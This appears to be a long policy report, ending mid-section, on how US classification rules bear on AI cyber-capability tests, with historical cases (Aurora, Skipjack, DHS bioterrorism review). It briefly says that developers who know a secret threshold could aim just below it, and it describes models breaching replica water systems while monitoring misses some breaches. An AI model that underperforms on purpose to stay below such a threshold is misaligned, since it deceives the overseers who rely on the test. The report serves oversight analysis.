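Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. These bans depend on the official's purpose, which is hard to prove. An embarrassing fact can still be classified if its release would do real damage. For example, revealing that an agency's monitoring software missed an intrusion might embarrass the agency, but it could also help attackers. A separate rule forbids classifying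 basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security, so a new statistical method for comparing models probably could not be classified.

If there is significant doubt about whether information needs to be secret, officials must leave it unclassified. If the doubt is about the classification level, they must choose the lower one. Neither rule gives an outsider a right to sue, but a person can cite both in an appeal inside the executive branch.

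The official must also set a date or event that will end the secrecy. If no earlier date or event is set, the secrecy lasts 10 years, and the official can extend this to 25 for sensitive material. An event often suits infrastructure better than a date. For example, a finding about a faulty pump controller could become public once the last affected utility has replaced the controller. A reviewer should therefore ask why a report on a repairable flaw carries a ten-year date. A leak does not automatically end the secrecy, so a reviewer who has read a secret report may be unable to correct a newspaper's account of it.

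### When a company's own results fall outside the rules

These rules do not cover a company's own test results, however alarming, unless the government commissioned the tests or controls the results. They would probably cover a joint test, such as the one an official described for Mythos.

It is less clear what the government can keep secret when a company sends it a copy of the company's own test report. Officials can classify their own analysis of the report, but having a copy does not obviously give them control of the original. A careful company would settle this in writing before sharing anything. The company also cannot freely publish secrets that officials have told it. It could publish "our model completed 62% of our tasks", but adding "two points above the government's threshold" would reveal the threshold.

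Government contractors and grantees who produce something they believe needs classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

Other restrictions can still stop a company from publishing unclassified results. The voluntary framework was due to include nondisclosure requirements, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Export controls may also apply, and a separate law governs information about nuclear weapons.

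### Sorting eight statements

The statements in this table come from an invented government report on tests against replica water systems. The answers are based on the 2009 order's criteria, and an experienced official might disagree with some of the answers.

| Statement | Publish? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The model crossed the threshold." | Yes | It reveals no method and no target. |
| "A covered model can take over a control network without human help." | Yes | Developers need the definition, and attackers gain nothing from it. |
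| "We wrongly counted two failed attempts as breaches." | Yes | Officials may not use secrecy to hide an error. |
| "Given a password, the model breached 34 of 40 replica water systems." | Yes, unless the replicas copy an identifiable site | It measures the model and does not show how to attack a real plant. |
| "The pass mark is 30 of the 50 tasks." | Doubtful | A developer could aim just below it, but it is of limited use without the tasks. |
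| "Our monitoring software missed nine of the 34 breaches." | No | An attacker could estimate the chance of getting caught. |
| "The model got in through an unrepaired flaw in this make of controller." | Not until owners have repaired it | It points attackers to real plants. |
| A working attack program | No | Anyone who obtained it could use it at once. |

The pass mark is the hardest part to decide on. The 2009 order favours publication if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, but the administration treats the pass mark as classified. Trump's order also lets agencies share it with developers "as appropriate". Developers are best placed to game it, so keeping it from everyone else does less to prevent gaming than it might seem.

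When a flaw has not been repaired, the utilities that own the faulty controllers have to know about it. An agency can share classified information with people at private infrastructure companies who have clearances and a need to know. In an emergency that threatens life or the defence of the homeland, an agency head can also disclose it to people without clearances. Often a plain warning will be enough, since a utility can install an update without knowing exactly how the flaw works.

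### Portion marking and compilation

Agencies must mark which portions of a document are classified, and at what level. Writers normally do this with a letter in front of each paragraph, such as (U) for unclassified or (S) for Secret. How a writer divides the text can therefore determine what becomes public. For example, the sentence "The model breached 34 of 40 replicas, mostly through a flaw in this make of controller" would be Secret as a single portion. If the writer put the count and the flaw in separate portions, the count could be unclassified.

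A reviewer who finds a long paragraph marked Secret should ask which words require the label. If only a small part of a document is secret, its writers should put that part in a classified annex whenever practicable. The director of ISOO can temporarily excuse an agency from portion marking, so if a report has no portion marks, the reviewer should ask to see the waiver.

Facts that are harmless separately can be sensitive together. Purchase records might show which controllers each water utility uses, and the manufacturers' websites might show which versions have flaws with no fix. A test report might give the model's success rate against each make. Someone who combined all three could list the water systems that are easiest to attack. An agency may classify such a compilation if it reveals a connection that the separate facts don't, and if that connection itself meets the tests for secrecy.

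The same reasoning could apply to a list of models that crossed the threshold. Suppose four models score 52, 58, 61 and 70 on a public hacking test, and the government announces that only the last two crossed the threshold. If the secret test ranks models in the same order, its pass mark must correspond to a public score above 58 and no higher than 61. A single announcement would reveal little, but a dozen might nearly reveal the pass mark. An official could use this as a reason to withhold every result, and whether that reason is good enough depends on how much harm a known pass mark would do. Whenever an agency relies on compilation, a checker should ask exactly what the combined facts reveal, because otherwise the argument could justify hiding almost anything.

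### The Leonard complaint

In 2011 J. William Leonard, a former director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), complained to the office that an NSA email had been marked Secret. The email, "What a Wonderful Success!", had been found at the home of Thomas Drake, a former NSA official, and prosecutors used it to support a felony charge that was later dismissed. *Defense, Critique of NSA Classification Action Released* (Aftergood 2012) describes the dispute.

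In November 2010 the NSA had justified the marking by writing that the email revealed technical details of its capabilities and a specific level of effort. Leonard compared this explanation with the email and found no technical details and nothing specific, only unclassified nicknames for programmes in a message meant to encourage staff.

In March 2011 the NSA gave another reason. It wrote that the email discussed a malicious attack on a government computer, and that revealing whether such an attack had succeeded would help an adversary plan the next one. Leonard agreed that an agency could classify specific information of this kind, but he found none in the email. He added that if the email had contained any, it should still have been secret, but it had been declassified in 2010. This last point is weaker than the others because information can become less sensitive over time.

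Leonard had served as an expert for Drake's defence, so he was not neutral. But the email became public in July 2012, so anyone could check his reading of it. An agency could use the NSA's second reason to withhold almost any AI test against a government network. Leonard's method would work there too, because a reviewer with access can ask which sentence reveals whether a particular attack succeeded.

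Under the 2009 order, officials who wrongly classify information can face the same penalties as those who leak it, from a reprimand to dismissal. Leonard wanted to hold senior officials at the NSA and the Justice Department accountable for letting the email support a prosecution. A year later ISOO still had not decided. Anyone inside or outside the government can send ISOO a complaint. Its director can order an agency to declassify information it classified in violation of the rules, but the agency can appeal to the president.

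### Internal challenges and the appeals panel

Anyone with authorised access, whether agency staff or a cleared external reviewer, can challenge a marking they believe in good faith is wrong. ISOO's *Classification Challenges* explains that the challenge must be in writing but only has to ask why the information is classified, or why at that level. The agency must provide for review by an impartial official or panel and must not punish the challenger. ISOO encourages people to ask informally first.

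The agency has 60 days to answer a classification challenge or to say in writing when it will. If 120 days pass without an answer, the challenger can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. If the agency refuses, the challenger must first appeal within the agency, which has 90 days to reply, according to the National Archives' *Classification Challenges*. The challenger then has 60 days from the final refusal, or from the missed deadline, to go to the panel. The information stays classified throughout. An agency does not have to process a challenge if the same information is in litigation or faced another challenge in the past two years.

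The panel has six seats, for the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor. The CIA can join when a case involves its own information. The NSA has no seat, but it is part of the Defense Department. The panel can reverse an agency's decision by a majority vote of the members present, and the agency head then has 60 days to ask the president to overrule the panel.

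From 1996 to the 2015 fiscal year, the panel reviewed more than 2,400 documents and released more information from about three-quarters of them, according to Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017). These figures may be a poor guide to how appeals over AI tests would turn out. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) found that a core group of researchers and historians had filed most of the appeals, often about records that had long been secret. An agency can argue much more easily that last month's test of a new model is still sensitive.

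The panel is also slow. In August 2026 it had more than 1,200 appeals waiting, over half of them because agencies had missed deadlines, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). A successful appeal can still affect many other documents, because ISOO (2026) requires agencies to update their classification guides to reflect the panel's rulings. If the panel ruled that an agency could publish that one model had crossed the threshold, withholding the same fact about the next model would be harder.

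### Requests from the public

People without clearances can request a mandatory declassification review, in which the agency must check whether a particular document still needs to be secret. The request must describe the document well enough for the agency to find it. Requests to an intelligence agency such as the NSA must come from an individual US citizen or permanent resident, so an organisation would need a staff member to file in their own name. Papers written by the current president's White House staff are exempt, as are certain operational intelligence files.

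The agency has a year to make a first decision and 180 days to decide an internal appeal. *Appeals of agency decisions denying declassification under mandatory review provisions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives the requester 60 days after a final refusal or a missed deadline to appeal to the panel. If the agency never made a first decision, the panel can send the case back and give the agency another year. A requester could therefore wait more than two years for a first answer, and developers may have replaced the model several times by then.

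The panel also cannot hear an appeal while a federal court is considering the same information. Because of Protect Democracy's lawsuit, the panel cannot take an appeal over the records in dispute. A requester should choose between the panel and a court before starting.

Apart from a Senate vote to release a secret, a freedom-of-information suit is the main way to have someone outside the executive branch decide what stays secret. An agency may withhold records as classified only if it has classified them properly under the executive order, so a judge can consider the order's main tests. The judge can also read the documents in private. The agency must release any part it can reasonably separate from the secret parts, so careful portion marking helps the requester.

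In practice judges usually defer to the agency and give substantial weight to its sworn explanation of the harm. The federal appeals court in Washington held in *Wolf v. CIA* (2007) that an explanation is sufficient if it appears "logical" or "plausible". A requester can rarely do what Leonard did, because only the agency has the document. An agency can even refuse to confirm that a record exists if its existence is classified.

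A requester can still check whether officials followed the procedure. Protect Democracy requested the voluntary framework four days after the White House official's remark about unclassified material, yet the government's refusal cited national security. Officials can classify a document after someone has requested it, but only one document at a time. The agency head, the deputy head or the senior official in charge of classification must take part personally or direct the decision. Protect Democracy could therefore ask whether anyone had classified the framework, who did so and when.

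## What overclassification costs

There is no reliable figure for how often officials get classification wrong. Appeals and lawsuits can't provide one because each covers only a few documents. Experienced officials have guessed that between 50% and 90% of classified information should not be secret. Inspectors who read samples of real documents have mostly counted marking errors, which are a different problem from unnecessary secrecy.

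### How much is wrongly classified

Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee in 2004 that about half of classified information was overclassified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, thought that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been secret. The 90% figure comes from Rodney McDaniel, a National Security Council official under President Reagan, who estimated that only about a tenth of classification protected legitimate secrets. All three had read a lot of secret material, but their figures were impressions, not results from a sample. It is also unclear whether they were counting documents, paragraphs or facts. A ten-paragraph report with only one paragraph that needs to be secret could count as properly classified or as 90% overclassified.

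Inspectors from the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification, aim to read about 1% of the documents that an agency reports having derivatively classified. They check the markings, the stated sources and whether the level is too high or too low. According to the office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), they read 161 documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34%. The most common fault was a missing list of sources, and a document without one may still deserve to be secret, so the 34% is not a rate of overclassification.

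The sample was also small and unusual. Four of the five agencies mainly used other agencies' secrets, and the inspectors struggled to find documents to review. One agency had reported creating hundreds, but most were email replies or forwards. Even with a random sample of 161, chance alone could have put the result anywhere from about 27% to 42%. This sample was not random, so it is a poor guide to classification at the NSA.

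ISOO's review of classification guides is more relevant to AI testing. A guide lists which facts are secret, at what level and for how long, and analysts apply it to every document they write on the subject. The office examined nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and found faults in eight. Three lacked specific reasons for secrecy or left too much of the decision to the user. A single error in a guide to AI tests could lead analysts to misclassify every report that relies on it.

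The closest thing to a direct measurement of overclassification comes from the Government Accountability Office's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006). Auditors examined 111 documents from the Office of the Secretary of Defense and questioned the decision to classify 29 of them, or 26%. They did not pick the documents at random, so the figure can't be extended to the rest of the Pentagon.

#### The Pentagon evaluation of 2013

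The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required inspectors general to check how well their agencies followed the classification rules. The DoD Inspector General's staff spent almost a year reviewing 1,260 classified documents and 342 classification guides for *DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2013). They also ran a survey and interviewed 21 original classification authorities and 129 derivative classifiers. They found "some instances" of overclassification, but their summary gives no number. A random sample of 1,260 documents would have been large enough to measure a rate of 10% to within about two percentage points.

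The evaluation used a narrow definition of overclassification, supplied by ISOO, which counted information only if it failed one of the standards for being classified at all. Read literally, this definition leaves out information that should be Secret but is marked Top Secret, even though the higher marking may shut out the one engineer who could check it.

The inspector general also concluded that the instances of overclassification had not prevented or delayed the release of information that needed no protection. This is hard to reconcile with the definition of overclassification, because information that fails the classification standards needs no protection as a national security secret, and marking it secret does delay its release. The inspector general may have meant only that nobody had intended to prevent or delay release.

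In *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark*, the Federation of American Scientists called the inspector general's evaluation superficial and objected that it dealt mainly with how officials classify information, not with whether the information deserved to be secret. The Federation conceded that the inspector general had no generally accepted definition of overclassification to work from.

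By December 2016 the Pentagon had carried out two of the 13 recommendations fully and the other 11 partly, according to findings quoted in The Black Vault's *Follow up to DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information*. In 2022 the inspector general was still warning about inaccurate and incomplete classification guides, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon's classification system lacks consistency, IG finds*. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 lists assessing overclassification as a focus of the board's meetings, so the government still seems to be working out how to measure it. A reviewer of an AI test shouldn't assume that any particular share of the test report is wrongly classified.

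### Who loses when a finding is wrongly secret

Secrecy reduces the number of people who might notice a mistake. In 1993 the government introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls with a secret NSA method and let officials with a warrant recover the key. The NSA later gave AT&T some test cards that used the same system. Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher, worked out without access to the secret design that the warrant feature relied on a 16-bit checksum, a short number that confirms the data is genuine. A checksum of that length has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could keep guessing until the card accepted fake data, and officials would then be unable to recover the key. The NSA's reviewers had either missed this flaw or thought it didn't matter.

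A company can't respond to a finding it isn't allowed to read. In June 2026 Anthropic could train a classifier against the Fable jailbreak because Amazon had shared its paper, whereas Lutnick's letter gave no details. A pump controller manufacturer could be in a worse position if a secret report named its product. Rumours might cost it sales, and even if the testers had used an old version, the manufacturer could not show customers that they had.

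#### Losing CAISI's public reports

When officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its evaluations, researchers lost a shared baseline. CAISI often tests versions of models with weakened safeguards, which outsiders rarely get. Suppose CAISI scores a model at 60% on a set of hacking tasks, and a university gets only 40% on the same tasks. The university can infer from the gap that its methods are missing something. Without CAISI's score, it might report 40% as the most the model can do.

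Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) argues that open findings help later researchers and benchmark designers. Budd also pointed to CAISI's published work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which businesses could use to decide what to avoid. At least one of the companies CAISI tests seems to have valued the center, since Gizmodo reports that OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI the week before the pause became public.

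It is hard to tell how much researchers have lost. Budd named only DeepSeek's models, and CAISI's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI never provided for public results. Researchers may therefore have mainly lost comparisons between Chinese and American models, and anything CAISI might have published later.

#### Slower oversight

Members of Congress usually have to read highly classified reports in a secure room and leave their notes there. They can't ask an engineer without a clearance whether the numbers make sense, and their staff need clearances. These rules are worth the trouble when a leak would do damage, but when a report is wrongly classified, they cause the same delays without protecting anything. One study of threats to the power grid took five years to reach the public. Misclassification can also cost the country millions of dollars in avoidable administration, according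 to a Government Accountability Office finding cited by the DoD Inspector General.

### The Aurora generator test

Overclassification also harms utilities when officials withhold information that utilities need to protect their equipment. The best-known case began on 4 March 2007, when engineers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator by sending commands to its circuit breakers. The Department of Homeland Security had sponsored the test, called Aurora, to find out whether hackers could wreck heavy machinery remotely.

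A generator that feeds the grid has to turn in step with it. The engineers' program opened the breakers to disconnect the generator, which sped up because it no longer had a load to drive. A fraction of a second later the program closed the breakers, and the grid wrenched the heavy rotor back into step. Relays are supposed to disconnect a machine in trouble, but they wait briefly so that they don't respond to every flicker, and the program closed the breakers again before the relays acted. After several rounds the generator was shaking, smoking and throwing off parts. It took about three minutes to destroy, and would have taken less if the engineers had not paused after each round to inspect the damage.

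The test showed that commands alone could cause physical harm. But the engineers already had access to the equipment, so the test provided little evidence of how easily an outsider could gain access.

#### What operators were told

The department restricted the details as "For Official Use Only", a label for sensitive but unclassified information, so the appeals for classified information did not cover them. Aurora is therefore not strictly a case of overclassification, but the restriction affected utilities in much the same way.

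On 21 June 2007 the power industry's warning centre, run by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), sent operators an advisory. It recommended voluntary short-, medium- and long-term protective measures but left out much of the engineering detail. In September CNN broadcast a video of the test, withholding some details at the department's request. The public could now watch the generator shake itself apart, but many engineers responsible for similar machines still didn't have a full explanation of how it had happened.

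#### How many acted

Nobody produced a reliable count of the utilities that responded. In October 2007 NERC assured a House subcommittee that much of the industry was responding. The following May the subcommittee's chairman, James Langevin, accused NERC of having misled it. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission staff interviewed about 30 utilities and found that their responses varied widely. In October 2010, more than three years after the first advisory, NERC sent a second alert with fuller technical advice and asked utilities to report their progress. Joe Weiss, a control-systems engineer who worked on the problem, has written that very few utilities installed the relays designed to stop the attack, even though the Defense Department offered some for free.

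If Weiss is right, secrecy can't be the whole explanation. Even free relays take work to install, and some engineers doubted that a hacker could reach the right breaker in a real substation. But the restrictions made those doubts harder to settle, because sceptical engineers couldn't study the test.

#### The release of 2014

Most of the records came out by mistake. On 3 July 2014 the department answered a freedom-of-information request about Operation Aurora, an unrelated hacking campaign against Google and other companies, by releasing about 840 pages on the generator test. Weiss objected that a few of the pages pointed to real sites where an attack could do damage and amounted to a target list. For seven years the department had withheld engineering details that utilities needed, and then it released site information it had good reason to protect. There is no public record of an attack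 that used the pages.

### Two cryptographic discoveries in late 2026

Around the start of December 2026, Anthropic published one set of discoveries about cryptography in full, while another set, from Anthropic and OpenAI, reached the public only as a general warning.

Infrastructure depends on public-key cryptography. It lets a control room send commands that nobody else can read, and lets a pump controller check that an update came from its manufacturer. Most older systems use RSA or elliptic curves, both of which a large quantum computer could break, so NIST has approved "post-quantum" replacements. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

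#### The published lattice results

Anthropic gave its lattice results to several cryptographers on 16 November. Two weeks later they published the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The new group had 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026).

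The main result was a new way for a quantum computer to attack some lattice problems. The group found that using it against NIST's standards would take far more computation than older attacks, which were already impractical. Even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions. The new method gains its advantage as each component of a lattice grows, but NIST's standards keep every component at size 256 and add more components to increase security.

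The group expected someone to improve the attack soon and recommended using the strongest settings each application can support. Anthropic said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in this type of lattice. Any cryptographer can compare these judgements with the papers.

The group also asked AI companies to publish their failed attacks, including which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. Anyone checking a classified AI test should ask for the same information, because a model's failure after an hour of trying is much weaker evidence of safety than failure after a month.

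#### The unpublished weaknesses

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The same day, the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agencies did not say which systems had become weaker, or by how much.

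Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that it had received a briefing but could not share all the details. In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. He then fell back on telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which the security consultant Shostack described as "not very clear" in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (2026).

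Experts tried to work out the answer from the NSA's list of algorithms to look for. The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, while RSA and a larger curve might do as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, thought the public wording could not settle the matter. The NSA's earlier guidance had already specified the larger curve and long RSA keys, so he would have expected the same choices with or without a new attack. He thought people should upgrade in either case.

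Hurst's advice may be enough for a utility with five controllers. A utility with 5,000, some using RSA and some using 256-bit curves, has to decide which to replace first. It could use Valsorda's reading to decide, but not the official warning.

It would also struggle to tell how urgent the work is. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported that Britain had kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems by mid-2027. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms. He had learned of it through classified channels and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

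#### The reasons for withholding them

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They test their models for the ability to find such weaknesses partly because early discovery gives defenders time to act. They did not say why they were withholding the methods, but defenders would gain little time if attackers learned the methods at the same time.

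Officials have not explained much either. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the problem as how to warn the public without causing panic or helping adversaries, but that is the journalists' wording. It quotes Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, only on the need for companies to act responsibly and cooperate with the government.

In its warning, the NSA does point out that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, which supports secrecy. A utility that upgrades next month can't protect a message that a foreign agency recorded last year, so publishing the method could expose years of old traffic even after everyone had upgraded.

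Naming the weak algorithms without revealing the method would help utilities set priorities. It would also tell a rival with a strong AI model where to look and that it would likely find something. But officials have already revealed that a valid discovery exists, and the companies point out that American labs are not the only ones doing this research. The value of keeping the names secret depends on how soon someone else will find the same weaknesses, which nobody can know.

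It is also unclear how much of this information is classified, since the labs made the discoveries themselves and may be keeping some of it private by choice.

#### What the comparison cannot show

The lattice results received an expert assessment within two weeks, while good engineers disagreed about what else had broken because the other weaknesses were unpublished. This does not show that officials should have published those weaknesses. Anthropic could safely publish the lattice attack because nobody can use it, but the others may be far more dangerous.

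It also doesn't show how much confusion the secrecy caused. Caputo and colleagues report that bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, plunged during the week of the warnings. But rumours that AI was about to crack encryption were already circulating, and Anthropic had published the lattice papers only two days before the NSA's warning, so investors could have been reacting to any of these. Outsiders don't know whether independent experts with clearances have examined the unpublished work. Whitehouse did not say who had established that the discovery was valid.

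### What disclosure has cost

Some of the worst harm has come from the release of working attack tools. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA, including EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. In May hackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used it to spread WannaCry, which locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The attack disrupted about a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and forced them to cancel thousands of appointments. In June Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in another attack, NotPetya, and a former White House official put the damage at about $10 billion.

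Secrecy also contributed to the harm. The NSA had reportedly used the flaw for years before it warned Microsoft, which released a patch only a month before the leak. Many hospitals had not installed the patch when WannaCry arrived.

Publishing a flaw can cause harm even when a fix exists. In December 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a huge number of programs, became public along with a working demonstration. The volunteers who maintain Log4j released a fix at about the same time. Within days, attackers were scanning the internet for vulnerable systems while many owners were still trying to find out whether they used Log4j. A utility, which may take years to update a controller, would be exposed for much longer.

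The Pentagon's inspector general warned in 2022 that classifying information at too low a level can also inform adversaries, according to Nextgov. The resulting harm is hard to measure. If a report revealed that the NSA could detect a particular hacking technique, a foreign agency might stop using it, and the NSA might never learn why the intrusions it used to catch had disappeared.

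## Commissioning cleared external reviewers

When a finding is too dangerous to publish, cleared external reviewers can read the secret evidence, test what they can, and tell the public whether the evidence supports the finding. The public can't repeat their work, so its value depends largely on terms that the agency and the reviewers agree on beforehand, such as who picks the reviewers, what they see, and who may cut material from their report. Officials tried this with a secret cipher in 1993 and a secret bioterrorism assessment in 2006, and the terms caused problems in both reviews.

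### The Skipjack review of 1993

The NSA secretly designed Skipjack, the cipher in the Clipper phone-encryption chip, and critics asked why anyone should trust it. When the Clinton administration announced the chip in April 1993, it promised to let outside experts study Skipjack and report publicly.

NIST, which was backing the scheme, invited 11 experts. They had to get a clearance and agree to publish their conclusions without revealing how the cipher worked. Six declined. The five who accepted were Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of BBN, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of Amperif. Maher had an interest in the outcome because he was working on a phone security device that AT&T was building around the chip.

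*SKIPJACK Review* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) describes the good access that the reviewers got. They met for three days in June at a research centre run by the Institute for Defense Analyses, where Skipjack's designer explained every feature of the cipher and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described the team's attempts to break it. Brickell then specified a set of tests. Denning worked at the NSA on running these and others based on suggestions from Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer, and NSA staff helped with the programming. Kent compared Skipjack with secret NSA ciphers that he already knew. The five reviewers met for another three days in July and dated their report 28 July, 37 days after they had started.

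They reached three conclusions:

- an attacker could not feasibly try every key for the next 30 to 40 years;
- there was "no significant risk" that anyone would find a shortcut;
- the cipher would remain strong even if its design became public.

The first conclusion came from a comparison with DES, the standard cipher of the time. Skipjack's keys were 24 bits longer, so trying them all would take 2<sup>24</sup>, or about 17 million, times as much work. If computing costs halved every 18 months, the cost of breaking Skipjack would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years to fall to the 1993 cost of breaking DES. This is reassuring only if DES was impractical to break in 1993. The reviewers assumed it was, because nobody had demonstrated an attack. In July 1998 a machine that cost less than $250,000 found a DES key in 56 hours.

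The second conclusion relied heavily on the NSA's own work. Dozens of NSA evaluators had tried to break Skipjack, and many had spent at least a year on it. Working full time, the five reviewers could do only about half a person-year of work in 37 days. They admitted this and said they had concentrated on how the NSA designed and evaluated the cipher, and had run several tests of their own. But the conclusion in their summary doesn't mention the limitation, and many people would have read only the summary.

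#### Blaze's discovery

NSA staff also briefed the five reviewers on the part of Clipper that gave officials access to calls. The reviewers put off judging it until a final report on the whole system, which does not seem to have appeared. Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher, found the weak checksum in that part in 1994, before the reviewers had reported on it.

In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that NSA staff visited his laboratory to answer questions, then invited him to their headquarters and gave him the test cards, prototypes for encrypting email. He asked to publish his findings, and they agreed. He worked as a volunteer without a contract, according to an article in the archive of EFF, a civil-liberties group.

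At the start of each session, the chip sent a 128-bit block containing an encrypted copy of the session key, which officials with a warrant could unlock. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid block. Blaze tested which blocks his card would accept. It rejected any block with a single bit changed and any block from an earlier session. But the card did not have the other device's secret key, so it must have relied on the checksum alone, which was short enough to guess.

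Blaze sent his paper to the NSA before he published it, and the *New York Times* put the story on its front page. NIST (1994) replied that the government had "clearly" met its basic design objective. An AT&T spokesman argued that the company's phones were different because they exchanged the block in real time and gave users no access to it. These features might have made the attack harder to use on a call, but they didn't strengthen the checksum.

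Blaze's result also weakened one of the reviewers' arguments for secrecy. They had written that publishing Skipjack would let people build devices that used the cipher without giving officials access. Blaze had found a way to use the cipher and prevent that access without knowing its design.

#### After the cipher became public

The NSA published Skipjack in 1998, after the government gave up on Clipper. Skipjack scrambles each message in 32 rounds. Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir showed in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (1999) that a 31-round version could be broken faster than by trying every key. As late as 2009, cryptographers knew of no such attack on all 32 rounds.

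So the reviewers were right that the full Skipjack cipher had no known shortcut, but a version with one fewer round did have one. They had checked Skipjack against a related technique, differential cryptanalysis, and reported only that this technique would not beat trying every key. The public would have learned more if they had reported how many rounds it could break. Reviewers of an AI test should likewise report how close the model came to succeeding. "The model failed to stop the pump" could mean that it never got into the network or that it failed at the last of nine steps.

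### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished a secret assessment that ranked 28 germs and toxins by the risk of a terrorist attack. DHS's contractor, Battelle, had built a model with 17 steps, from the decision to attack to the response. Experts estimated the probability of each outcome at each step. The model multiplied the probabilities along each path and combined the result with the expected number of deaths.

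DHS asked the National Research Council, which ran expert studies for the National Academies, to review the method. The council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007) drew solely on two days of briefings that the review committee attended in August 2006. It suggested improvements but found that DHS had mostly followed accepted practice in risk analysis.

The committee changed its mind after reading the secret assessment. Its draft final report advised DHS to correct the assessment's problems before basing decisions on it. The published version, the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), identified mathematical and statistical mistakes that had "corrupted results".

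DHS disputed the committee's reason for changing its mind. DHS (2008) wrote that it had sent the assessment to the chair and another member in October 2006, at least three months before the interim report came out, and that the committee already knew about most of what it later criticised. Whoever was to blame for the delay, the reviewers were much less critical of the assessment when they had only heard DHS describe it.

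#### The dispute over method

The committee mainly objected that the model treated terrorists' decisions as chance events with fixed probabilities, like earthquakes. Terrorists watch the defences and choose what is likely to work. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written by five committee members, argued that a model should work out the terrorist's best choice instead of asking experts to guess it. DHS replied that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims when they estimated the probabilities. It also polled outside experts, who found the approach reasonable or at least debatable.

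The same dispute could arise over an AI test. If a new model can breach most water systems once it has a password, attackers have more reason to steal one, and an expert estimate based on past thefts will be too low.

DHS also scaled its results in a way the committee couldn't check, dividing each agent's risk by the total for all 28 so that the shares added up to 1. If there were only three agents, with expected deaths of 500, 300 and 200, their shares would be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the same as if the expected deaths were 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000. A chapter of the final report, the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, notes that DHS never gave the total, which the committee needed to verify the scaling and recover the actual numbers. DHS answered that it had explained the method and that White House officials had wanted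 only relative risks, but someone deciding how much to spend on vaccines would need the actual numbers.

DHS had a stronger case on the disease model. It accused the committee of criticising a type of model that the 2006 assessment had used for only six of the 28 agents. DHS blamed a February 2007 briefing about its plans for the next assessment. An epidemiologist from outside the committee had heard part of that briefing and emailed his impressions, and nearly identical passages appeared in the committee's draft. DHS pointed out that the Academies' peer reviewers could not have caught such a mistake because they were not allowed to read the secret assessment. Parnell and colleagues maintained that the committee had reviewed all the details of the 2006 work, but did not answer this charge specifically.

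#### The security review and what followed

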